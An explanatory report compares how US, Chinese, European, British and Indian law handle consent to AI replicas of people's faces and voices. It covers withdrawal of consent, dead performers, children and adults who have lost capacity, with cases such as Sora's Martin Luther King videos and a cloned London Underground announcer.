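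Suppose a company sells an app that lets customers type a sentence and hear it read in the voice of any of forty famous actors and singers, none of whom has agreed. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the relevant facts are that the app's primary function is to produce identifiable people's voices and that the company knows it has no permission. The company could argue, weakly, that the statute refers to "a particular, identifiable individual" and the app copies forty, but each of those voices belongs to a particular person.

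The federal wording removes the objection by covering one or more "specifically identified" individuals. A product is unlawful under the bill if any of these is true:

- Its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of such people.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- The company promotes it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone else who does.

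The celebrity app meets all three descriptions. If each star sued and received the $25,000 minimum, the company would owe $1 million, or more if its profits from the voices were larger.

Suppose a general speech tool reads documents aloud in fifty synthetic voices that belong to nobody in particular. It also clones any voice from a short recording once the user ticks a box to claim permission. A user uploads a colleague's voice message, uses the clone of her voice to insult their employer and posts the result.

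The user is liable, but the toolmaker probably isn't. The tool is mainly for ordinary narration, and its cloning feature copies whoever the user chooses, not a particular person the company selected. For the same reasons, the tool fits none of the three federal descriptions unless the company advertises it as a way to copy specific people without their permission. A blog post promoting a "Barack Obama voice simulator", like the one in the complaint about Speechify, could count as such advertising if Obama hadn't agreed.

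The bill also includes an express safe harbour under which a company that supplies a tool would not be liable, "directly or secondarily", for the replicas its users publish, unless the tool itself is of the prohibited kind. This protection doesn't depend on what the company knows about its users or whether it checks for consent. A company that relies on a ticked box would have the same protection as one that makes the depicted person read a random sentence aloud and compares the voices.

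Even a website that only cloned voices might escape liability. A plaintiff could argue that users identify a specific person when they upload a recording of that person's voice. But if many customers clone their own voices, or those of people who have agreed, the website has a significant lawful use. The plaintiff would have a better case with evidence that the company built the service around a few celebrities and added the upload button to disguise this.

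The Tennessee and federal rules would cover some developers who give their work away. Suppose a hobbyist retrains a general speech model on one singer's recordings and publishes the result for anyone to download. The new model is meant to produce her voice, and the hobbyist knows that she hasn't agreed, so both rules seem to apply. The developer who released the original model would probably not be liable.

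There is a reasonable case for protecting developers of general tools, since the same software can restore the voice of someone who has lost it or dub a film under a valid contract, and developers can't supervise every customer. If they had to pay for each misuse, small companies might stop offering cloning while large ones absorbed the cost. But Congress could protect developers on condition that they take reasonable steps to confirm the depicted person's consent. The bill already protects platforms only if they follow a removal procedure, and it's hard to see why the company whose software makes the copy should have to do less.

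The safe harbour covers a company for supplying the tool, but not for publishing replicas itself, so it wouldn't obviously protect Google over a voice it chose as NotebookLM's default host. It also applies only to claims under the bill. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a cloning company for unfair practices, and some state claims would survive.

### What would remain of state law

Sponsors of the NO FAKES Act want a national right, but the bill would leave a good deal of state law in place. It would displace state claims over digital replicas in "expressive works", which it does not define. It exempts state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, and any claim about digital replicas that existed under state law on 2 January 2025. The U.S. Senate text separately preserves state claims from before that date against suppliers of tools "capable of producing"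 replicas.

The NO FAKES Act would mainly preempt later state laws. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, describes the effect as preempting "future state laws". The ELVIS Act is old enough to be exempt, so a singer in Nashville could still use it, including its criminal penalties and its rule on tools. A film company working nationwide would have to follow the federal rule and every older state rule that applies to it.

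That could matter soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments that month, and they think states may act on technology faster than Congress. If NO FAKES passed, a legislature that wanted to hold toolmakers liable for skipping consent checks might be two years too late, at least for replicas in songs and films.

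### Supporters, changes and status

The bill has support from Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). Technology firms may support it partly because of its safe harbour for general tools. Sixteen senators from both parties sponsor it. Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads it with the Democrat Chris Coons, presents it as protection for "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Mitch Glazier, who heads the record companies' trade association, said it would secure free expression while "reducing litigation" (IPWatchdog, *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed earlier versions and warned that they would lead to censorship.

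The sponsors list three changes from the 2025 bill: a procedure for users to contest removals, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for music streaming. None of these affects what counts as consent, but the committee's changes in June did, by requiring an adult's own signature and keeping the right out of bankruptcy proceedings.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar on 24 June. BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the latest action in late August, and the full Senate appears not to have voted on the bill by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January (Goldberg, *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*). The Senate passed the boxing bill covered in Goldberg's article after the election, without a roll call. NO FAKES could in principle pass as quickly, but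 the House would have to approve it too. If Congress doesn't pass the bill in time, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce a fifth version.

### Arguments for and against property

The best argument for the federal right is that it would help people who aren't famous. A woman whose cloned voice turns up in an online video has no contract with the person who made it and no lost fees to claim. Many state laws would give her nothing unless the use was commercial. The bill would give her at least $5,000 for each video, her lawyer's fees if she won, and a way to make the platform identify an anonymous poster. She would still have to find the video, and she would collect little if the person she sued had no money.

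Treating permission as property also makes it easier to trade on clear terms. A studio knows whom to ask and what the document must contain, and a performer can license their likeness for one film without giving up the other rights. The classification also has a legal advantage, because Section 230, which shields websites from liability, doesn't limit intellectual property law. The NO FAKES Act is such a law by its own terms, so a platform that ignored a valid notice couldn't use Section 230 as a defense. Congress could write a similar exception for a privacy right, but it would have to do so expressly.

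Critics of a property approach can reply that people often sell property cheaply and in bulk. Suppose a company gives each of its 500 new employees a form that licenses their replica for ten years, for "training and customer-service videos about our products". The description is probably specific enough, and most people will sign the form along with their tax forms. If an employee leaves after two years, the company could keep using her replica in new videos for another eight.

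A ban on outright sale doesn't prevent this, because the bill allows exclusive licences and treats anyone who acquires the right to authorise a replica as a "right holder". A company with a broad exclusive licence could approve uses by others within its terms, sue people who used a replica without its permission, and possibly stop the depicted person from making a competing replica of herself. When the licence reached its ten-year limit, the company could ask her for another ten years.

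Employers can already ask for such permission, though, and many states don't limit how long it lasts. The ELVIS Act sets no maximum length for a licence and doesn't require a description of the uses. The federal conditions would be an improvement in those states. But a right that is easy to license and expensive to infringe could give companies more reason to collect permissions from people whose permission wasn't previously worth buying. Ending a replica licence when the job ends, or limiting exclusive licences to a year or two, would protect employees more than dropping the word "property".

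A different worry is that companies will hold the working replica even though the person it copies owns the right. In *Illusions of Control*, Binker Cosen (2026) argues that services that let customers make replicas of themselves shift control from the customer to the platform at each stage. The company stores the trained model, sets the price and the content rules, and decides what else it may do with the recordings. Customers who want to withdraw only part of their permission may have to accept everything or leave.

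The bill defines a digital replica as a representation embodied in a recording, an image or a transmission. Binker Cosen defines it as the persistent system that can keep producing such representations without the person taking part. Under that definition, looking only at the finished video misses much of what the platform controls. Binker Cosen cites the video avatar company Synthesia, whose rules on subjects such as legal advice and religious practices depend partly on the customer's subscription. A customer's own replica may therefore be unable to talk about her religion unless she pays for a better plan.

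Suppose a teacher has a company make an avatar of her to present her lessons, and three years later the company doubles its price. She can download the finished videos but usually can't take the trained avatar to a competitor. The NO FAKES Act would let her stop the company from publishing new videos of her without permission, but it wouldn't require the company to keep the avatar running at the old price or give her the model.

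This objection weakens the claim that a property right gives people control more than it weakens the case for the right itself. The teacher would be worse off without the ability to refuse, but she would also need rules on portability and on changes to subscription terms, which the bill doesn't provide. Copyright has a similar limit, because a novelist can own every word of a book and still depend on the shop that sells it. The teacher's position is more awkward because the product being sold also responds to people under her name.

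## Consent rules in Europe and Asia

Under the NO FAKES Act, control over a replica would be property, but an actor could not permanently sell a studio the right to use her face in any film, even for $2 million. If she could, the studio could put her face in a film she hates or sell the right to a company she has never heard of, and she would have no say.

China and most of Europe base their consent rules on a personal right. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes European personality rights as non-transferable, mainly defensive and only partly commercial. An actor can permit a use and charge for it, but she keeps the right to object.

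How easily a person can end a deal that lets a studio use her likeness depends on the country. Article 992 of China's Civil Code forbids people to waive or transfer their personality rights, though they may license their likeness. If the licence has no clear end date, either side can end it with reasonable notice. If it runs for a fixed term, she needs a good reason to end it early and may have to compensate the studio. The studio could argue that "for good" is a clear term, but a licence she can never end is hard to tell apart from the transfer that the code forbids. Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, she can withdraw her consent at any time, although the studio may reply that its legal basis for using her face is the contract, not her consent.

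A studio will pay an actor less for permission that might end, so these limits leave her worse off if she would rather have the money now. The case for them is that at thirty she can't know what a studio will use her face for when she is sixty, and audiences will still see her in whatever it makes.

### China: the user asks, and the service reminds the user

Before 2021, Chinese law forbade using someone's likeness for profit without consent. The Civil Code dropped the profit condition. Article 1019 now forbids making, using or publishing a likeness without consent, with exceptions such as news reporting, and Article 1023 extends these rules to voices. Because the rules cover making a likeness, a user who clones a colleague's voice could infringe her rights even if the file never leaves the user's laptop. This would not be an infringement under the US bill.

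China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for software that generates or alters media, took effect in January 2023. A service that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to notify the person depicted and get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use and not to a bundle of terms. The service must also verify the user's real identity, but the rules don't require it to contact the depicted person or check any evidence that they agreed. This resembles the tick box at an American cloning site, except that Chinese authorities can more easily find a user who ignored the prompt.

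In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled against two companies over an AI copy of a voice actor's voice. The actor, whom the court identified only by her surname, Yin, had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company allowed a software company to use and modify them, and the software company used them to build and sell a text-to-speech voice. Yin came across videos narrated in what sounded like her own voice. The court held that an AI voice falls within a person's rights if listeners can connect it with that person through its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. It also held that the media company's copyright did not allow it to license an AI copy of her voice. The two companies had to pay her 250,000 yuan, roughly $35,000.

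The software company's licence came from a company that couldn't consent on Yin's behalf. A developer that buys recordings in China therefore has to check what the speaker agreed to, as well as whether the seller holds the copyright. However, the court didn't order damages from businesses further down the supply chain because it found they weren't at fault, so a company that buys a finished synthetic voice in good faith has less reason to check the speaker's consent.

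In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for "digital virtual humans", such as synthetic presenters. Anyone using one to offer a service to the public would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information to model a person, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). The draft would also ban digital humans that evade face or voice recognition, according to Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes*. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects the consent rule to matter particularly for "lookalike" spokespeople, so an advertiser might not avoid it by hiring a double.

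The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) listed the regulator as still processing the responses. The draft is separate from China's rules on human-like AI companions (Latham & Watkins, 2026), which were due to take effect on 15 July 2026.

### Faces and voices under the GDPR

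The GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. A person's voice message is personal data, and so is an AI replica of their voice, even if they never spoke the words in it.

Biometric data is a narrower category, covering data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that makes it possible to identify them. A face template computed from a holiday photo can be biometric data, but the photo alone isn't. The GDPR forbids processing biometric data *in order to identify* someone unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A voice-cloning service that computes a speaker embedding to check whether two recordings come from the same person is clearly trying to identify her. If it computes the same embedding to build a clone, it can argue that it only wants to reproduce the sound, and that the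 ordinary rules apply. The safety check may therefore need explicit consent more clearly than the cloning does, though a careful service would ask for explicit consent to both.

Under the ordinary rules, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can also rely on a contract with the person, or on a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests don't outweigh. A broadcaster that recreates a politician's voice to explain how deepfakes work might be able to rely on legitimate interest, but a shop that puts a customer's face in its advertisements probably couldn't.

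A company that relies on consent must meet the GDPR's demanding definition of it, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The MP Chi Onwurah quotes the definition in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*. Consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, given by a statement or clear affirmative action. The company must also be able to demonstrate that the person being copied consented, and it can't do that with a box ticked by the user.

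The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, such as a man making a birthday video of his sister for the family. The exemption does not cover the company whose software he uses, and he generally loses it if he posts the video publicly.

The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Protect yourself at all times*, argues that these rights, including the rights to object and to have data erased, give people no "clear-cut basis" for preventing a replica. That fairly describes what a lawyer can promise a client, since the outcome may depend on which legal ground the company chose and how a regulator weighs it. But most of the uncertainty concerns news, art and companies that have a contract with the person copied. A site that clones a stranger's voice for a prankster has no contract with that person and a weak claim to a legitimate interest.

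### Why a label is not permission

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. This duty applied from 2 August 2026, according to *Current Law and the Metaverse* (Passoja, 2026), a slide presentation by an actor who campaigns for identity rights.

The EU AI Act's labelling duty doesn't require consent from the person shown. A cosmetics company could generate a realistic video of a woman praising its face cream, put "made with AI" in the corner, and meet the duty without ever contacting her. She could still complain under the GDPR, because the Act's recitals state that meeting the duty doesn't make the content lawful under other rules. If she had agreed to the video and taken a fee, the company would still need the label, because her consent protects her but doesn't keep viewers from being misled.

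The disclosure duty also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, such as pranksters, because the Act doesn't count them as "deployers", its word for those who must disclose. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a discreet disclosure is enough. Permission does matter under the Act's ban on AI systems for making sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. Deutschlandfunk's *EU-Verbot von KI-Systemen für sexualisierte Deepfakes in Kraft* (2026) reports that this ban is in force.

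### Denmark's bill

Denmark's government wants to add a right over realistic imitations to the Copyright Act. It agreed on the plan with six opposition parties in June 2025, but didn't introduce a bill before the general election. A draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) set a start date of 31 March 2026, and a Verfassungsblog post published five days before then still gave that as the expected date. In July, CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) listed Denmark among countries that already had "effective laws".

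Denmark had no such law then. Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill, L 49, on 8 October 2026, and parliament held the first reading two weeks later, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* (2026). Parliament scheduled the third reading, when it takes its final vote, for 3 December, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness* (2026). The government proposes that the law take effect in January 2027. Cyprus's parliament had already adopted a similar right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

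Section 73a of the Danish bill would forbid publicly sharing a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance, voice or movements without their consent. It covers everyone, including foreigners. A separate section protects performers against imitations of their performances. As with the US bill, a user could still make a replica and keep it private.

The biggest difference from the US bill, NO FAKES, is that in Denmark the person who shares an imitation would have to prove that the depicted person consented. A user whose colleague agreed over lunch to appear in a birthday video would probably not be liable under NO FAKES. In Denmark he would need evidence of the conversation, and if she denied it he might lose even though he was telling the truth. That is harsh on honest people who make informal agreements, but a text message saying "fine, go ahead" would protect him, and it is much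 easier for him to keep one than for her to prove that she never agreed.

Satire, parody and political criticism are generally exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A realistic sketch of a finance minister dancing on a pile of tax returns would probably be exempt, but a realistic video of him announcing that the banks will close tomorrow might not be, even if its maker meant it as a joke. Breaking section 73a would lead to civil claims for removal and compensation, with no new criminal penalty.

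The Danish bill would protect a person's likeness through a right modelled on intellectual property. Passoja welcomes the bill for making a likeness licensable and transferable, while Verfassungsblog considers it a significant departure from the European tradition. But the bill would also let people withdraw consent to future publication, although a contract may affect how that works. Because a buyer might have to stop publishing, the buyer would get only a limited right, and on this point the bill looks closer to a personal right than its place in copyright law suggests. Whether the actor could sell her face permanently in Denmark depends largely on how far courts let a contract restrict withdrawal.

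### Britain and India

English law has no general right over one's face or voice. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2015 when Rihanna sued the retailer Arcadia over a T-shirt with her picture on it, though she won her claim for passing off. Media Drum World's *What UK law does if a deepfake clones your face or voice* (2026) lists three requirements for such a claim: a reputation, a misleading impression of endorsement, and damage. A private person usually cannot meet the first, because her endorsement would not influence what people buy. Defamation law may help if a replica harms her good name, and the criminal offences so far concern sexually explicit fakes. Data protection law is therefore the most general route.

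The UK government accepted in a March 2026 report that existing law doesn't give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI, Deepfakes And Image Rights*, 2026). In a statement to Parliament on 18 March, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), it promised a consultation on digital replicas that summer. In October it moved the date to the end of 2026, and by 30 November the consultation still hadn't opened.

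More than 5,000 members of the performers' union Equity have signed a letter calling for two rights, according to Biometric Update. One is a property right that performers could license for particular purposes and periods. The other is a personal right, for everyone, to object to an unauthorised replica. Together, these would let actors earn money from their faces without giving up all control, provided that studios couldn't make them sign away the right to object as a condition of the job.

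Google warned that a personality right could threaten free expression, and OpenAI told ministers that existing laws could deal with replicas if targeted legislation filled the gaps, Media Drum World reported. Google's concern is serious if the right covers every use of a face, because it could then restrict biographies and cartoons. The concern is weaker if the right covers only realistic replicas and has a satire exemption like Denmark's. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as a gap, and existing laws leave most of the problem unaddressed for people without a commercial reputation.

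Onwurah's bill, which she planned to present on 9 September, would go further and ban the *creation* of a "digital twin" without explicit consent. Her provisional definition also refers to a person's values and preferences, and she has in mind the profiles platforms build to target advertising. A rule that broad would be difficult to apply to both voice clones and shopping recommendations. Bills introduced under the procedure she chose also rarely become law.

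In India, courts have moved faster than the legislature, mostly to protect film stars and singers. In 2023, the Delhi High Court ordered websites and sellers to stop misusing the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including through AI. The Bombay High Court made a similar interim order for the singer Arijit Singh in 2024, directed partly at tools that turned other voices into his. Such orders can bind defendants whom the star hasn't yet identified. They rest largely on the star's reputation and its commercial value, so they are of little use to someone who has neither. According to Passoja, India's rules of February 2026 require labels on synthetic content and fast removal. As in the EU, however, a label doesn't show that the person gave permission.

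### A person whose face has no market value

In the earlier example, a man posts a recording of a colleague's cloned voice insulting their employer. Nobody would have paid the colleague to use her voice.

| | Does she need to be well known? | Who needs her permission? | What she could seek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | No | The man; the cloning service only has to prompt him | Removal, an apology, and damages for serious distress |
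| EU, under the GDPR | No | The man and the service, if they rely on consent | Erasure, compensation for distress, and a regulator's investigation |
| Denmark, if L 49 passes | No | The man, who must prove he had it | Removal and compensation, as well as her GDPR rights |
| United Kingdom | For passing off, yes; for data protection, no | As under the GDPR | Much the same as in the EU, and damages for defamation if the clone harmed her reputation |
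| India | For orders like Kapoor's, in practice yes | Unclear for an ordinary person | Mainly general privacy and defamation claims |

On paper, a person whose face or voice is copied without consent has a stronger claim in China or the EU than in the many US states that require a commercial use. But none of these European and Asian systems guarantees a fixed sum like the minimum award in the US bill, and if a court awards only a few hundred euros for distress, the person's legal costs could exceed the award.

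Her cheapest option is probably a complaint to a data-protection authority, which is free in the EU and the UK and doesn't require her to show that her voice had commercial value. The authority can investigate the cloning service as well as the man, and order the service to change how it obtains consent, which would also help other people whose voice messages are uploaded. But it may not take up one office prank among thousands of other complaints.

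## Withdrawal, death and people who cannot consent

The colleague whose voice a prankster cloned never gave permission. Someone who did give it may later want to end it, and withdrawal could then do up to three things:

- stop people from making new copies
- delete the stored recording, face scan or voice model
- recall copies that people have already made

Google's avatars offer the first two but very little of the third. According to Google's help page, someone who loses access to another person's Gemini avatar keeps the images and videos they have already made with it. Deleting the avatar also removes the owner's recorded face and voice from Google's systems, but not the videos the owner has published.

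YouTube also keeps published videos after an owner deletes an avatar, according to PetaPixel. The owner can delete those videos separately, because they made the originals. A woman who shared her Gemini avatar with her brother would have to ask him to delete the videos he made with it, and she might not know how many there are. Sora went further by letting people delete any video in the app that contained their cameo, but no app can remove a file from the phones of people who have downloaded it.

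Deleting a voice is simple when a service copies it from a short recording, and hard when the voice was part of a general model's training data. Some services train a separate model on one person. They can delete that model, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep making new recordings.

Withdrawal also requires a company that can act on it. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Lovo, the cloning company that Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued, filed for bankruptcy and that a judge stayed their case on 11 June 2026. Customers who validly agreed to a clone might also have trouble finding someone to delete it after a company fails.

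### The producer who has finished the film

Recalling copies can be unfair to people who relied on the permission. Suppose the actor in the submarine thriller agreed to the scene in which a wave sweeps her replica down a corridor. The film has cost $30 million and opens in a month, and she now wants the scene removed. The producer can argue as follows:

1. She knew that he would spend money because she had agreed.
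2. He has spent it, and deleting her scan won't get it back.
3. Other people's work is in the film too.
4. If performers could stop a finished film, they could demand a second fee just before the premiere, and investors would avoid films with replicas.

The actor might reply that people can withdraw from a medical trial at any moment, whatever the researchers have spent. But withdrawing from a trial prevents something from being done to the patient's body, whereas the actor's scene is already finished, and her consent to it included letting audiences see it.

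The producer seems right about this film, but he can't use the same argument for a sequel he hasn't started. His argument is also weaker if an editor can replace the scene in an afternoon, and it fails if he misled the woman about the scene, because then she never validly agreed. Her brother has even less reason to object if she asks him to take down a wedding video that took him an hour to make.

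The NO FAKES Act would let the producer keep using a finished work after the licence expired. Denmark's bill could help the actor, because the film hasn't opened yet and she could withdraw consent to future publication, although her contract might prevent this. If the film can do without the scene, a reasonable compromise is to let her withdraw but require her to pay for the wasted work, as Chinese law may when someone ends a fixed-term licence early.

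### Permission after death in California and New York

A dead person can't withdraw consent, so permission with no end date becomes permanent when the person dies, unless someone else has the power to end it.

California's rules on dead celebrities long covered merchandise and advertising but largely exempted films and songs. AB 1836, in force since 1 January 2025 according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, extended them to digital replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings. Under the California Legislature's *California AB 1836* (2024), anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without the rights holders' consent owes them $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The exceptions include news, satire, scholarship and biographical works, but a biographical work loses its exemption if it intentionally creates the false impression that it is an authentic recording of the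 person.

The right covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, so it won't help most families. It lasts for 70 years after death. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill mentions James Dean, whom a film production cast as a digital replica in 2019. He died in 1955, so by that count the right in his likeness expired in 2025.

People can leave the right to anyone in a will. If they don't, it goes to their closest family, and whoever holds more than half can decide for everyone. Suppose an actor dies without a will and leaves a widow and two children. The widow owns half and each child a quarter, so the widow and one child can license a replica over the other child's objection. The two children can't do so without her, because together they own exactly half. None of them can recover damages for uses before they registered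 their claim with the state.

New York has had a law on dead performers since May 2021, and an amendment took effect on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm MSK. The law applies to people who lived in the state when they died and who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Originally, a producer could put a performer's replica in a scripted film without permission if the credits and related advertisements clearly stated that nobody had authorised it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that defence and the exemption for recordings that merely imitate a voice. But plaintiffs must now show that the user knew the material was an unauthorised replica. The minimum award is $2,000.

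Both states uphold contracts in which people assigned these rights while they were alive. This protects a producer who made a deal with an actor shortly before she died, but it may also preserve a broad, decades-old contract that was not written with AI in mind.

### Martin Luther King on Sora

When OpenAI launched Sora, living public figures were supposed to opt in, but users could depict historical figures without anyone's permission. They made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, among others. In early October 2025 OpenAI said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block a likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported that OpenAI didn't define "recently".

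Martin Luther King died in 1968, so he would probably not have counted as recently deceased. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes how Sora users made videos of him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Gutierrez (2025) reported that his daughter Bernice King objected to what she called "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image. On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request. Their statement also said that estates could ask OpenAI not to use a likeness, this time without requiring that the death be recent.

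King's estate still had to opt out, and the videos had already spread to other sites. An agency executive had recently described requests to OpenAI as "slow and cumbersome" and said there was no formal process, according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. Figures who had no active estate, or whose families didn't know whom to contact, were probably worse off than King.

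The block on King, though, was broader than AB 1836 would require. That law's exceptions would let a student use a replica of him in a short biographical film, but the student could no longer make one with Sora. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, sympathised with the family but worried that powerful politicians might use similar pressure to stop AI companies from mocking them. That is a good reason to treat living politicians differently, but a less persuasive objection to blocking King, since the student can still use archive footage or an actor.

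### The voice of "Mind the Gap"

Phil Sayer, who recorded "Mind the Gap" announcements for the London Underground, died in 2016. In 2026 his widow, the voice artist Elinor Hamilton, learned that the voice-cloning website Fish Audio was offering a copy of his voice under his name. She said someone had uploaded his voice "by ticking a box", according to LBC's *Family of 'Mind the Gap' voice Phil Sayer fight for AI Clone*. Fish Audio asked her to prove who she was and to send his death certificate before it would remove the clone. She didn't want the company to know where or how he had died.

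Fish Audio didn't respond to LBC, and the clone was still available when LBC published its report. Ahmed, who runs the competing cloning company Resemble AI, wrote on 26 June that people had used the clone more than a thousand times.

The family had already made their own clone of his voice with ElevenLabs to update announcements for a rail operator. Hamilton writes in *I Think I'm A Clone Now* that ElevenLabs also required a death certificate, along with proof that she was his next of kin and her reasons for wanting the clone. It is therefore reasonable to request a death certificate from someone who wants to copy a dead man's voice. Fish Audio asked for one only when his widow wanted to stop the copying, and it could have suspended the clone while it checked.

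Mathilde Pavis, a lawyer working with a group of affected voice artists, told LBC that they should have a fairly strong case for removal, partly under data-protection law. That law covers only living people, so it will help the living members of the group more than Sayer's family. Hamilton says the estate owns the intellectual property in his voice, but the law firm CMS (2026) points out that UK law has no general right to own a voice. The copyright in his recordings, which she says belongs to the studio, may be more useful if the uploader copied one of them.

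### Do heirs consent for the dead?

Consent is a person's own act, so nobody can give it for someone who has died. When heirs agree to a replica, they may be judging what the dead person would have wanted, or they may be exercising a right that now belongs to them.

California and New York created a right of the second kind. Heirs in California exercise it for their own benefit, can sell it to a stranger, and don't have to consider what the dead person would have wanted. Suppose a singer who hated gambling leaves everything to her nephew, and he licenses her voice to a casino. The licence is valid even though the singer never consented to it and may not have realised that she was leaving him the rights to her voice.

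Sayer's family tried to judge what he would have wanted. They asked whether the announcements continued a job he had started, and whether he would have recorded them himself. Hamilton writes that they debated this for hours. They ruled out commercials and corporate narration, partly because living artists need the work. A widow and sons who knew his work are well placed to guess what he would have wanted, though Hamilton told LBC that she still argued with herself about whether she was doing right by him.

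Relatives can also have a complaint of their own. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people who sent her AI videos of him to "stop doing this to him and to me". Her distress is a reason to stop sending them even if she owns no rights in his likeness and he would have found the videos funny.

These are good reasons to ask the family, but they become weaker with time. Seventy years after a death, the right may belong to a grandchild who never met the person or to a company that bought it as an investment. A right that ended when the spouse and children died would protect the people who knew the dead person, although it would sell for less.

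People can reduce the guesswork by deciding while they are alive how their copies may be used. Hamilton's will gives her twins control of her voice clone for an agreed period and only for rail announcements. She has consented to this use herself, but the twins will be largely responsible for holding themselves to its limits.

### What a family's permission leaves open

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that even an agreement within the family may settle less than it seems to. They examined the public web pages of 93 products: 29 that offer AI versions of dead people, 24 ordinary online memorials, 17 products for remembering pets, and 23 other tools that can copy a person's voice, face or personality. For 53 of the products, the only visible check on the uploader's authority was the uploader's own word, and for another 12 it was unclear what check applied, if any.

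Shi and DiFranzo rated the public information about consent or authority as "thin" for 82 of 93 products, and the information about how to object as thin for 82 too. The consent figure includes all 24 ordinary memorials, which the coding rules classed as thin, but without them it is still high, at 58 of 69. One researcher did the main coding, and nobody opened accounts or sent test complaints. The results therefore show how little a worried relative can learn from a website, but not how the companies handle complaints.

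Shi and DiFranzo also compared four cases. In one, Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him. His wife, who wasn't sure she would use it, was reportedly to own it and decide whether to delete it. Bommer's permission was unusually clear, but the company could change its models after his death, so the software might later say things in his voice that he had no chance to consider.

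In 2024, strangers posted AI videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang. His father asked for a video to be removed and said that nobody had consulted the family. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the family's permission wouldn't have shown that the words in the videos came from anything Qiao had said. Other people may also have a claim. If a widower builds a chatbot from his wife's messages, it may reveal what her sister told her in confidence, and his permission doesn't cover the sister.

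They propose that companies give everyone affected a hearing, but not a veto. A company would have to receive the objection, preserve the disputed material, identify who had authorised the replica and explain its decision. This would have helped Hamilton, but it doesn't settle a case where a brother wants an avatar of their mother and his sister doesn't. California's rule would block the avatar if the siblings are the only heirs and their mother's voice had commercial value, because each would own half the rights and neither could authorise it alone. That seems the right default, because the brother can still listen to real recordings of his mother.

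### Children

A parent who agrees to a replica of their child is deciding for someone who may later disagree. Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, as reprinted in a recent state bill, a parent or guardian gives consent for commercial uses of a minor's voice or likeness. The NO FAKES Act would generally end such licences when the child turns 18, so a licence signed for a 15-year-old would last three years at most.

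The end date matters because parents may want the money or the attention. It also limits what a producer can claim for relying on the permission, since he knew the girl hadn't made the decision herself. Removing her from a finished film would still be hard on everyone else who worked on it. But if her parents used a replica of her in advertisements on their own video channel, they could and should delete the advertisements when she asked.

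A child's refusal should count from a younger age than their consent. A 14-year-old may not understand what a five-year licence allows, but she knows she doesn't want her classmates to see a video of her singing. Parents have no authority to consent to some uses, most obviously sexual images.

Google and YouTube avoid these questions by allowing only adults to create recorded avatars. Google also tells account owners not to let minors record themselves. The adults-only rule is sensible for a feature that lets other people use the likeness, but it doesn't stop an adult from uploading a child's photograph to a service that makes copies from pictures, where the only check may be a ticked box.

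### Adults who have lost the capacity to decide

People who lose their voice may still be able to decide whether to have it cloned. Randy Travis and Jennifer Wexton needed software to recreate their voices, but nobody else had to consent on their behalf. A man with advanced dementia, however, may be able to read a sentence aloud without understanding that a company will use it to clone his voice.

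A liveness check doesn't test understanding, and a person who doesn't understand what the replica is for may still pass if a relative helps them follow the instructions. To test that, somebody would have to explain the replica and ask the person to describe its purpose in their own words. The answer might differ from one day to the next, so it would be worth asking again.

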